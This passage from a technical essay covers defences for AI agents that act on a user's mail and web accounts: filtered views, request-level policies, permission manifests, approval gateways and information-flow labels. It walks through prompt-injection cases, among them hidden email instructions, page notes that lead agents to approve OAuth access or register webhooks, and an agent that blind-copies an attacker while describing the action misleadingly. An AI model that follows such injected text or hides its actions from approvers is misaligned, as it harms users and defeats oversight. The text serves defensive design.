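The layer filters the mailbox by keeping the read token itself and giving the agent a search function that covers only selected messages. For Ruth's errand, it selects mail from the airline's domain in the last 90 days, so the agent can read only 12 of the 20,000 messages, or 0.06% of the mailbox.

The agent can still find the confirmation among the 12, read the flight number and date, and then change the booking. It can't read the shop's password-reset message because that came from the shop's domain. The view also leaves out the stranger's email, so its hidden instruction never reaches the model. If the agent picks up the same instruction elsewhere, such as in a calendar invitation, its search for the shop's reset messages finds nothing.

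Several details can break this filter:

- If the layer simply adds the sender and date to the agent's own search text, the agent may be able to escape them with an operator such as OR. The layer has to check each message that comes back.
- The same check must apply when the agent requests a message by its identifier or opens a whole conversation, because a conversation can include messages from other senders.
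- Anyone can write the airline's address in the "From" line. The layer should require that the message passed the mail provider's check on the sending domain.
- The domain has to match exactly. A stranger can register a domain that merely contains the airline's name.

Real mail from the airline can also carry hostile text. If the airline's website lets visitors email an itinerary with a personal note, the stranger can put the instruction in the note. The message would pass every sender check, but the agent still couldn't read the shop's reset message.

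Ruth could instead label the messages the agent may read, either by hand or with a rule at her mail provider. This works for senders she didn't think of in advance, and she can include one message without including everything else from that sender. The agent must not be able to apply the label itself, or it could give itself access to any message whose identifier it had.

But suppose Ruth booked through a travel agency, which sent the confirmation from its own domain. The 12 messages then contain only offers and perhaps the confirmation for another trip. The agent may report that it can't find the booking, or it may mistake the other trip for the right one and change the wrong flight. The layer can reduce this risk by checking the flight's date against Ruth's request before allowing a change.

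The agent could ask for a wider filter, but a hijacked agent could ask for one that includes the shop. Ruth should therefore decide, and the prompt should show her what the wider filter would add, for example "31 messages from agency.example". The layer shouldn't show the agent that count, because the agent could use such counts to work out what is in the hidden mail. *Authorization Architectures* recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. A narrow mail filter is likely to do worst on wrongful refusals.

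### Password resets and login codes

Besides reset links, other messages in the mailbox can give away another account, such as links that log the user in without a password, codes for new devices, and lists of backup codes. Old links have often expired, but the stranger can request a new one at any time.

The sender filter removes most of these messages, but not the airline's own. If the stranger clicks "forgot password" on the airline's website, the reset message comes from the right domain within the last 90 days, so it appears in the view as a thirteenth message. The layer can exclude messages that arrive after the task begins. But this also hides the new confirmation the airline sends once the agent has changed the flight, so the agent would have to check the booking on the airline's website.

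The layer therefore needs a second filter that looks for login mail from any sender. A program can search for phrases such as "reset your password", short numbers near the word "code", and links that contain long random strings. It can also keep a list of the addresses that large services use to send such messages.

The filter can easily miss these signs. The code may be in an image or a PDF, or the message may be in a language the rules don't cover. A small shop might write "Here's the link you asked for", and an employee might type a new password into a reply. The filter can also withhold a message the agent needs, since some airlines call a booking reference a "booking code".

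Suppose 160 of Ruth's 20,000 messages are login mail, and the filter withholds 95% of them but also 1% of everything else. On its own, it would let 8 dangerous messages through and hide about 198 harmless ones. The figure of 8 understates the risk, because the stranger chooses which service to attack. If one shop's reset messages always get past the filter, the stranger can request as many as needed from that shop.

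The layer should therefore first select mail from the senders that the task requires, then remove login mail from that selection. If it instead starts with the whole mailbox and removes whatever looks dangerous, any unusual message that it fails to recognize could leak. Ruth can reduce the risk further by having important accounts send their reset links to a second mailbox that no agent can use.

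### Redacted records and named references

The layer can also reduce the airline's confirmation to a record like this:

```
airline: airline.example
flight: XA418
departure: Wednesday 9 December, 08:40
booking reference: BOOKING-REF-1
```

An ordinary program can produce such a record if the airline's messages have a fixed layout. It can also require each field to have the right form, such as two letters and up to four digits for the flight number. An instruction to forward mail wouldn't fit in a field like that, but it could fit in a free-text field for special requests, so the layer should leave that field out.

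The program stops working when the airline changes its layout, and it can't handle an email in which a person describes a trip. A language model could extract the fields in both cases, but the hidden text might influence it. The data minimizer in AgentSandbox has this weakness because it is a prompted model. The layer can reduce the harm by using a model without tools and still checking the format of every field.

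The last line of the record contains a named reference instead of a value. When the agent enters "BOOKING-REF-1" on the airline's website, the layer replaces it with the real booking reference. The real one is worth hiding from the agent because many airlines let anyone who has it and the passenger's surname view or change the booking. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in a store of named private data.

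As with a token placeholder, the layer must insert the real value only in the right place and hide it in replies. Hiding it matters more here because the airline's page is likely to display the booking reference.

Named references suit values that the agent only has to pass on, such as card and passport numbers. The agent can't reason about a value it doesn't have. If the layer also hid the departure time, the agent couldn't tell whether this was the Wednesday flight or compare the time with the calendar. For Ruth's errand, the layer therefore needs to show the flight and the date but hide the booking reference.

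### Giving the agent its own account

Instead of filtering her own mailbox, Ruth could create a separate one for the agent and forward the messages it needs. She could forward them by hand or set up a rule at her mail provider that forwards everything from the airline. The agent's token would then work only for the new mailbox, which would contain only the messages she had forwarded.

The strongest argument for a separate mailbox is that the rest of Ruth's mail isn't in it. If the layer's filter failed or somebody stole the agent's token, the other 19,988 messages would still be out of reach. A separate mailbox also makes providers' access limits more useful. Microsoft's controls, for example, can restrict an app to one mailbox but not to one sender, so giving the airline's mail its own mailbox limits the agent to that sender's mail. Messages that the agent sends come from its own address,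 so recipients can tell them from Ruth's, and she can stop the agent by closing its account.

Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent in a company a managed identity with least-privilege roles, and warns that an agent without them may have access to more data than intended. An agent with its own identity can still have access to someone else's mail, so this isn't quite an argument for a separate mailbox. But an organisation that already gives agents identities can fairly easily give them mailboxes too.

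With forwarding, Ruth still has to choose the right messages. A forwarding rule for the airline's domain misses the travel agency's confirmation, just as the filter does, and it passes on the airline's password-reset messages unless she excludes them. The agent also can't search messages she didn't forward. Ruth can add a sender to the layer's filter in the middle of a task, but a new forwarding rule usually applies only to future mail, so she would have to find and forward the old message herself.

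Strangers who learn the new address can write to the agent directly, so the mailbox should accept mail only from Ruth's address. The messages she forwards can still contain hidden text and may no longer carry the original proof of who sent them. She should also never use the new address to recover another account.

Separate accounts work for only some of the services in Ruth's errand. She can share her calendar with the agent's account so that it shows when she is busy but not why, which is enough for the agent to check whether Thursday is free. She can't share her airline booking in the same limited way, because whoever changes the flight needs access to the booking. Her sister may also distrust a message about changed travel plans if it comes from the agent's unfamiliar address.

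For regular jobs with predictable senders, such as collecting receipts, a separate mailbox is better because a mistake in the layer exposes so little. A filtered view suits jobs that depend on old mail or on senders nobody can list beforehand. Either approach could work for Ruth's flight. If she has the confirmation in front of her, forwarding that one message is simplest.

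## Checking each action on an account

Ruth's agent now has the flight details but still has to change the booking and email her sister. If it acts by calling named functions, as IronCurtain's agent does, the bastion layer can check each argument against a rule. If the agent works in a browser, the layer may receive only a command to click a point on the screen.

### Why clicks are hard to check

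People want rules about deleting mail or spending money, but a browser agent's commands are clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch a semantic gap. A click at the same coordinates can open a message or delete it, depending on the website, the state of the page and the screen's resolution.

Banning one kind of command doesn't help much, because the agent can usually reach the same page another way. In a documented attack on OpenAI's browser agent Operator, a GitHub issue contained instructions to get the user's private email address from Hacker News and pass it to the attacker. When Meng and colleagues stopped another agent from opening Hacker News directly, it could still search for the site on DuckDuckGo and click the result.

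Button labels are unreliable too, because whoever controls the page can rename them, as LayerX did with the "Share" button.

### ceLLMate checks web requests

For a click to change something in an account, the browser normally has to send an HTTP request to the website's server. ceLLMate, a Chrome extension built by Meng and colleagues, checks these requests instead of the clicks. It works with any agent that uses the browser.

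For example, an attacker would want to add their own SSH key to a user's account on GitLab, a code-hosting site, because the key would let them access the user's code without a password. The agent might reach the form for adding a key through a menu, a search or a link, and submit it with a click or the Enter key, but the browser always sends a POST request to `/-/user_settings/ssh_keys`. ceLLMate can refuse that request however the agent reached the form and whatever the button was called.

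Checking each action requires a list of what the website's requests mean. Meng and colleagues propose an agent sitemap, a file in which a website's developers describe every request that matters for security. Each entry contains the method and address pattern that identify the request, and a name for the action, such as "PlaceOrder". The researchers wrote a sitemap for 51 GitLab functions by hand, using GitLab's source code, which already links each address to the code that handles it.

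The developers, or another trusted party, then write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition. Suppose a user asks an agent to look at her Amazon cart and check out if the total is under 50 dollars. The policies for that task would have this effect:

| Request to Amazon | Name in the sitemap | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GET the cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST a change to the cart | UpdateCart | Refuse, because the task doesn't need it |
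| POST the order | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is at most $50 |

The spending limit is harder to enforce than the table suggests, because the order request doesn't include the total. The extension has to read the total from the checkout page and store it, since the browser has already left that page when it sends the order. If the agent changes a quantity and orders immediately, the stored total may be out of date, so a small proxy delays the agent until the page has updated. The agent could also place two orders of $49 each. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count orders and allow only one.

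Meng and colleagues assume that the agent can't use the browser's developer tools. An agent that can run its own scripts in a page, as Claude for Chrome could in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, might be able to change the displayed total before ordering. A payment card with a $50 limit would be a useful second check, because nothing on the page can change the limit.

### Choosing a policy for the task

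Few users would write such rules for every task, so ceLLMate has a language model choose from the existing policies. The model predicts which websites the task needs. For each site, it then selects the smallest sufficient set of policies and fills in values such as the $50. The user confirms or corrects the selection, which stays fixed during the task. The model reads only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so an injection on a web page can't influence its choice.

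If Ruth typed "Move my Wednesday flight to Thursday and tell my sister", ceLLMate would grant no access, because the request doesn't name a website. She would have to name the airline and her mail provider.

Meng and colleagues require a site's policies to form a partial order by the actions they allow, so that one choice is always the least privileged. A partial order doesn't guarantee this, because two policies can each allow something the other doesn't, as Xu found with Microsoft's permissions. Developers would have to design their policies to avoid such pairs.

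Meng and colleagues tested the selection step on 209 tasks adapted from an existing benchmark, covering shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. Two researchers labelled the minimal set of policies for each task. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 chose exactly that set in 94.4% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. The models did less well on 32 shopping tasks that also required them to fill in values, getting both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of them.

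One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart, and others granted too many permissions or too few. The accuracy figures count these errors equally, although only excess permissions help an attacker. At 95% accuracy, a user with one errand a day would get a wrong selection about 18 times a year and would have to notice each error in the confirmation dialog.

### The WASP tests and ceLLMate's limits

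WASP is a benchmark for prompt injection against web agents. When Meng and colleagues repeated its ready-made attacks, fewer than 17% succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7% against the other models, which was too few to test a defence. They therefore wrote 12 scripts that carried out WASP's attacker goals on GitLab directly, as if an injection had already taken full control of the agent. These included attempts to create access tokens, delete projects and register an attacker's SSH key. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue and to upvote one.

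ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is good evidence that the enforcement works, because the result didn't depend on a model resisting the attack. However, every goal required an action that the policy didn't allow. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's attacks on Reddit, which mostly use ordinary comments for phishing or harassment. ceLLMate doesn't judge what a permitted comment says, so a hijacked agent could also put a secret in a comment on GitLab.

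The speed test ran 11 automated navigation steps on GitLab 30 times. The steps took an average of 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with 100 entries in the sitemap, and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300. Browser agents usually spend much more time waiting for the model, so users would hardly notice the added delay.

The design depends on several assumptions:

- The browser is trustworthy, and no other extension interferes with its requests.
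- The agent can act only within web pages, and can't change browser settings or open local files.
- The user's request is honest and names the websites.
- The sitemap is complete and correct. If it isn't, protection falls back to whatever the browser and the model offer today.

ceLLMate also doesn't check WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates. Nor does it track where data came from. If the agent reads a hostile message and then sends a permitted request, ceLLMate checks only whether the policy allows the request.

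In Ruth's set-up, the proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic could apply the same rules, and another browser extension couldn't interfere with them there. But the proxy handles the code that the airline's server sends, not the finished page, so it might not be able to read a total that the page calculates.

### AgentBound's permission manifests

An agent that calls functions avoids the problem with clicks, but the program behind a function can itself be malicious. Many agents reach their tools through MCP servers, which often run on the user's computer with the user's full rights. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Google Maps server that looks harmless but, when it runs, assembles a different address from a list of character codes and sends its requests there.

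AgentBound gives each server a manifest, similar to an Android app's permission list. The manifest lists the general capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the server first runs, the user narrows these to particular folders or web addresses. The server runs in a container that blocks everything else.

Existing servers don't have manifests, so Bühler and colleagues generated them for 296 popular ones. For each server, GPT-5 mini read the code and documentation and drafted five manifests, giving a reason for every capability. GPT-5 then merged the five drafts into one. According to the merged manifests, 83% of servers needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files.

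The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. Going by the published percentages, 17 developers accepted their manifests, four rejected them, four were still discussing them, and 71 didn't reply. The headline accuracy of 80.9% seems to be 17 out of 21, which leaves out the manifests still under discussion.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, and the generated versions agreed with theirs on 96.5% of individual capabilities. This figure makes the generated manifests look more accurate than they are, because most servers need only a few of the capabilities on the list, so "not needed" is usually the right answer. By a stricter measure, 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most errors were missing capabilities, which would stop a server from working but wouldn't expose anything.

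Bühler and colleagues then tried AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It fully stopped eight of them and blocked some of the attacks from a ninth. It blocked the fake Maps server, which tried to contact an address that wasn't on its list of allowed addresses. It couldn't stop a clock server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the model used a separate wallet tool that was allowed to make them. The container delayed a server's start by at most about 0.4 seconds and added less than a millisecond to each operation after that.

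A manifest could restrict Ruth's mail connector to her mail provider's address, so that malicious code in the connector couldn't send her messages anywhere else. But it couldn't control who receives her mail, so the layer also needs rules about each function's arguments. For Ruth's errand, they might look like this:

| Function | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search mail | Allow for messages from the airline |
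| Change booking | Allow for Ruth's Wednesday flight, to a flight on Thursday, and ask her before paying a fee |
| Send email | Allow one message, to her sister |
| Anything else, such as adding a forwarding rule | Refuse |

The layer can apply the rule about Thursday because the new date is a separate argument. It has no such rule for the text of the email, so the agent could still ask Ruth's sister for money.

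### What an approval request must show

The layer can refer an action to Ruth if the rules don't settle it, but her decision depends on what the request shows her. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so the user has no reason to refuse.

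Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests, with 20 people assigned to each of four versions of the prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
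| Arguments, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version included the attachment's source (raw invoice rows) and its intended recipient (the auditor). To include the source, the layer has to track which data went into each file.

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but the benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the version that stated it than with the full log (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse in ordinary use, where nearly every request is harmless and they have less reason to look closely.

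### Executing exactly what the person approved

A good approval prompt is useless if the agent can change the action after the user approves it. European payment rules address the same problem for bank customers by requiring the code that confirms a payment to be linked to the amount and payee the customer was shown. Changing either makes the code invalid.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply this idea to agents:

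1. A gateway outside the agent's control turns the requested call into a fixed record.
2. It builds the prompt from that record. If the prompt includes the agent's own explanation, the gateway marks it as untrusted.
3. The user approves with a passkey on her phone, which signs a hash of the record.
4. The gateway executes the stored record, once, and nothing else.

If Ruth approves a change to the 9:10 flight for a $40 fee, the agent can't use her approval for another flight or a higher fee.

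The second step matters because a hijacked agent can describe its actions misleadingly. In a test by Kodathala and colleagues, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent blind-copied the attacker and left that out of its description. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the request when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the gateway's prompt, which listed both recipients.

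Across all such tests, the models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the gateway's prompt. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. No people took part, so the figures don't measure how carefully Ruth would read. A separate phone added no measurable protection over a trusted prompt on the user's computer.

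Existing products often don't ensure that the action executed is the one the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent frameworks and could test this in eight. In four of those, something could change the action after the user approved it.

### Approval as a habit

People may also stop reading the prompts. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed code written by AI agents at least ten times, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Over the same span, their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

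The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They think habit better explains the drop in comments, but they can't rule out that the code improved. Reviewing code also takes hours or days, so the effect may be different for a prompt that Ruth can dismiss in a second.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, found that they could describe paying less attention to an agent's work but might not recognise it as it happened. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated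 approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A system that treats Ruth's past approvals as her preferences could therefore permanently allow actions she approved because she was tired.

Supervision still has some value. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on manipulative web pages, such as ones with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to be manipulated when supervising an agent, although they had to split their attention between its plan and its actions on the screen.

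Standing rules might reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested them on 113 people without a software background. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

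The group with rules got fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but its rate of blocking overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that was asked to approve every action. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through when asked. The three set-ups differed in several ways, so the study can't show why people with rules approved more. The study also didn't involve an attacker, and the assistant overreached by itself.

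Deriving the rules from Ruth's errand would be better than asking her about broad categories. Her errand never requires a forwarding rule, so the layer can refuse one without asking. It should save its questions for actions such as paying a fee or writing to a new recipient. It also needs a limit on how many questions the agent can trigger, because a hijacked agent could keep asking until she gives in. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, floods of questions succeeded against a simulated person 45% to 60% of the time, even with their gateway in place.

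### When the agent clicks "Approve"

Some approval screens come from the web service instead of the bastion layer. When another company's app requests access to Ruth's mailbox, her mail provider shows her a consent screen. An agent in her logged-in browser can click to approve the request for her. The app then keeps its access after the agent has finished, even if Ruth revokes the agent's own access.

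In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested how easily text on a page can cause this. His agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in an open-source browser framework. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that an access review was blocking the export and told the reader to choose the default positive option. A link led to a consent screen on another site, where an app called Billing Export Helper requested access to the user's workspace.

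In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete the setup tasks in a guide. The note there gave an outside address for a webhook, a setting that makes a service automatically send an account's events to that address.

| Condition | Runs | Access granted or webhook registered |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile note, no defence | 73 | 73 |
| Harmless note | 92 | 0 |
| Hostile note, with a written warning to the model | 10 | 7 |
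| Hostile note, with a check at the service | 70 | 0 |
| User's task requests the action, with the same check | 73 | 73 |

The warning told the model that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. Hossen tried it only with Haiku and the consent screen. With the same warning, only one of ten attacks succeeded on an earlier version of the pages, which labelled the note as untrusted and used standard consent wording. A warning that works on clearly labelled test pages may therefore fail on ordinary ones.

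The check at the service compared every request with a list, fixed before the agent started, of the apps and accounts or webhook addresses named in the user's task. The agents sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, often more than once, and the service rejected it every time. In a further test, the user had named one account and the page requested access to another. Haiku submitted the approval in all five of its runs, and the check stopped each one. GPT-5.5 didn't submit it in any of its eight runs.

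The attack probably wouldn't succeed every time against every agent or on every website. Each scenario used a single note, and an older model, GPT-5.4, gave the approval in only four of ten runs on the earlier pages. Hossen's test server had no login and never asked for extra confirmation. His program for building the list recognised only two fixed phrasings of the task, so the study doesn't show how well software could work out permissions from ordinary requests.

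Several checks outside the page could stop such an attack on Ruth. A request filter like ceLLMate's would block requests to approve an app or register a webhook, because neither is part of her errand. Domain-level egress control would help only if the consent screen were on a site that the errand doesn't need.

If a task requires a webhook, the proxy can compare the address in the request with the one Ruth gave. A consent screen is harder to check this way. In Hossen's test, the approval request didn't contain the names of the app and the account, which only the service had on record. A proxy could therefore block all approvals but couldn't tell which ones the user wanted.

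The simplest rule is that the agent may never approve access for another app, so Ruth must approve any such access herself in her own browser. A service could enforce this by requiring a passkey before each approval, as long as the bastion layer doesn't supply the passkey automatically.

Even then, the attack may reach Ruth through the agent's report. In 49 of the 53 consent runs that the service blocked, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step. Ruth might follow that advice and click "Approve" herself. The layer should tell her directly which request it refused, and that her errand didn't require it.

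## Tracking private data from one account to another

Suppose Ruth also asks her agent to tell her hotel that she will arrive a day late. The bastion layer allows the agent to read the airline's confirmation email and to submit the contact form on the hotel's website. The form asks guests for their full flight details, so the agent pastes in the whole email, including Ruth's passport number. The rules allow both actions, but together they disclose the email to the hotel.

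The layer's other checks don't catch this. The filtered view has to include the confirmation because the agent needs it for the errand. A request filter like ceLLMate's can check that the form goes to the hotel, but it has no record of where the text came from. Searching the form for Ruth's passport number works only if the agent hasn't reformatted the number.

An attacker can also split a leak on purpose. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes three attacks that need no prompt injection. In the first, the attacker asks for information through one channel and collects it through another, so a consent check tied to a single conversation doesn't link the two. In the second, the attacker gives the agent a shared page with an empty section to fill in, which makes the disclosure look like ordinary teamwork. In the third, the attacker mixes true and false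 records about someone, asks the agent to clean up the list, and learns which records are true from the ones it refuses to delete.

The agents' prompts in these tests included an elaborate consent procedure. It had limited leakage to between 1.9% and 3.0% of private items under older attacks, but the new attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6%. Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, labels private records by source and, outside the model, checks every call that writes or shares anything. With FlowSeal, leakage fell to at most 3.3%, and agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. On live Gmail and Notion services, leakage from the clean-up attack was 34.7% with an earlier defence and zero with FlowSeal. FlowSeal still relies on a language model for one step, comparing outgoing text with the protected records.

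### Labels and what happens when data mixes

FlowSeal is a form of information flow control, which labels data by its source and checks the labels wherever the data would leave. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* divides the method into three steps:

1. Label every piece of data that the agent takes in.
2. Give anything derived from that data a label at least as strict as those of its sources.
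3. Compare the label with a policy before each tool call.

A label can be the set of people who may read the data. If the agent writes a text *z* using documents *x* and *y*, the people who may read *z* are those who could already read both:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to reply to his unanswered email, which includes a preview of the quarterly sales from Priya and a message from Marco, who isn't authorised to learn the figures yet. Priya's message has the permitted readers {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. After the agent has read both, anything it writes has only {Alex}, so it can't answer Marco without Alex's approval. The rule would prevent a leak here even though no one is attacking the agent. If Priya had copied Marco in, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

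Labels also have to account for decisions based on private data. Suppose a program sends a friend "yes" if Ruth's passport expires this year and "no" otherwise. The program copies none of the passport's data into the message, but the friend still learns whether the passport expires this year. To track this kind of leak, a system has to apply the label of the data that decided a branch to whatever happens inside that branch. Many systems track only copied data because labelling branches as well makes far more of a program's output count as private.

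### Confidentiality and integrity

The sets of readers protect confidentiality, meaning that they limit who can learn something. Integrity labels record who could have influenced the data. They combine in the opposite way, because anyone who could have written either source may have influenced the result:

writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

Most agent designs reduce integrity to two levels, "trusted" and "untrusted", and treat anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted. Ruth's passport number is confidential and trusted. The stranger's email about cheap fares is untrusted, but the agent doesn't need to hide it from the stranger.

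*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives one policy for each kind of label. The integrity policy allows a consequential action, such as changing a flight, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The confidentiality policy allows data to go out only if every recipient may read it. The confidentiality policy alone would keep the stranger from getting Ruth's reset message, but the stranger could still make the agent cancel her flight. If the agent had only the integrity policy, it could still leak the confirmation by its own mistake.

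Text can do damage without containing any instruction to the agent. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) distinguishes untrusted data that reaches the content of an action from untrusted data that determines which action the agent takes. If a user asks for a news summary by email, for example, a phishing link in one of the articles can end up in a message that the user appears to have written. The second kind occurs if a user asks the agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and a fake guide determines which commands the agent executes.

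### CaMeL and Fides

Once a model reads an untrusted email, that email could affect everything the model writes afterwards, so the whole conversation becomes untrusted. Two designs from 2025 avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. Both build on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which a second, quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, has a model write a complete program from the user's request before it gets any data from the accounts. According to Stanley and colleagues, the program is in a modified version of Python, and a special interpreter tracks the labels as it runs the program. The stranger's email can't add a step because the program already exists when the agent reads the email. But the program also can't adapt to what the agent finds, so a model couldn't write one in advance for a request such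 as "do whatever the airline's email asks".

Fides, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has, Fides stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can use the variable without reading its contents, for example to insert an email's text into a message. If the next step depends on the contents, it can query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer to "Does this email ask for a meeting?" gives an attacker control of only one bit, which is too little to carry an injected instruction. The planning model can also read the contents itself, but the conversation takes on the stricter label and loses access to some actions.

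*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that both designs trust the user, the planning model and the software behind the tools. Both designs also need correct labels and a correct policy. Fides tracks copied data but not branches, so an attacker who can watch the agent's actions may learn something from its choices.

### The cost of labelling too much

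Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used for AgentSandbox. They compared Fides with an ordinary agent and with one that kept a single label for the whole conversation. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
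| One label for the conversation | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

An agent with a single label completes fewer tasks because one untrusted item blocks most later actions. Travel tasks are the exception, since the policy allows many of the travel tools even after the agent has read untrusted text. Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the single-label agent, and 16 points more with o1, a better model that made fewer mistakes with the variables. Some of the remaining losses are intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the integrity policy forbids.

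No attack got past the policies, whereas 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent. But the labels fitted the test unusually well, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Nobody has a list of the fields that attacks will use in a real mailbox.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons make information flow control look worse than it is. The ordinary agent gets credit for actions that a careful user would want to approve first, but Fides gets no credit for a task that needs even one approval. Their agent, Prudentia, is a version of Fides that uses the labels when it plans. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than Fides and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

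Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement makes the whole email trusted, including any instructions hidden in white text on a white background, so the user could endorse an instruction they have never seen.

Microsoft has started adding these methods to its products. GitHub's MCP server can label what it returns, marking text from public repositories as untrusted and text from private ones as trusted. GitHub's command-line agent can check those labels, but the feature is experimental and doesn't yet cover every tool.

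### The five parts of GAAP

CaMeL and Fides track labels only within a task. Ruth's agent may give the airline her passport number on Monday and get it back on Tuesday in another task. Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) to follow data across tasks as well. GAAP also labels each item by name, so it can treat a passport number differently from a frequent-flyer number. It doesn't require trust in the model, the model's supplier or the user's prompt.

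The first part is a private data store, which gives the model named references such as "date of birth" instead of values. The name is also the label, so a hijacked model can't fetch one item and label it as another. One test attack told the agent to use the user's Social Security number wherever a phone number was needed. The value kept its original label, so GAAP checked the permission for the Social Security number. If an item is missing from the store, the user has to supply it or confirm a value GAAP found in her files.

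A permission database records which items each outside party may receive. Each row contains an item, a party and either "allow" or "deny". If there is no row for a disclosure, GAAP asks the user and normally saves her answer, although she can allow the disclosure just once. One row covers every tool that could send the item to that party. The company that runs the model counts as an outside party, so the model can read a private value only with permission.

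Service annotations specify who receives the data sent to each tool and which of those values may come back later. A food-ordering service, for example, returns the list of dishes but never the password. Without annotations, GAAP has to assume the widest possible sharing, and might ask for permission to share everything in the file system with everyone reachable by email. With them, it can ask whether to send feedback.txt to one address.

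Annotating a service takes minutes, and Stanley and colleagues hope that volunteers will maintain a public library of annotations. An incorrect annotation can remove a label that should have stayed. Even their sample annotation for sending email identifies only the recipient, although they note elsewhere that the mail provider also receives the text.

The disclosure log records each item GAAP has sent out, with the recipient, the time and the tool call. When a service returns data, GAAP adds to that data the labels of everything the service has received before, except those the annotations rule out.

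The last part is the plan interpreter. The model can't call tools directly, so it writes a plan of numbered steps. Each step either calls a tool or compares two values to choose the next step. The interpreter executes the plan, carries the labels from step to step and checks the permissions before every call. Stanley and colleagues created a new language for these plans because existing tools for tracking data through ordinary Python don't cover all of Python's features.

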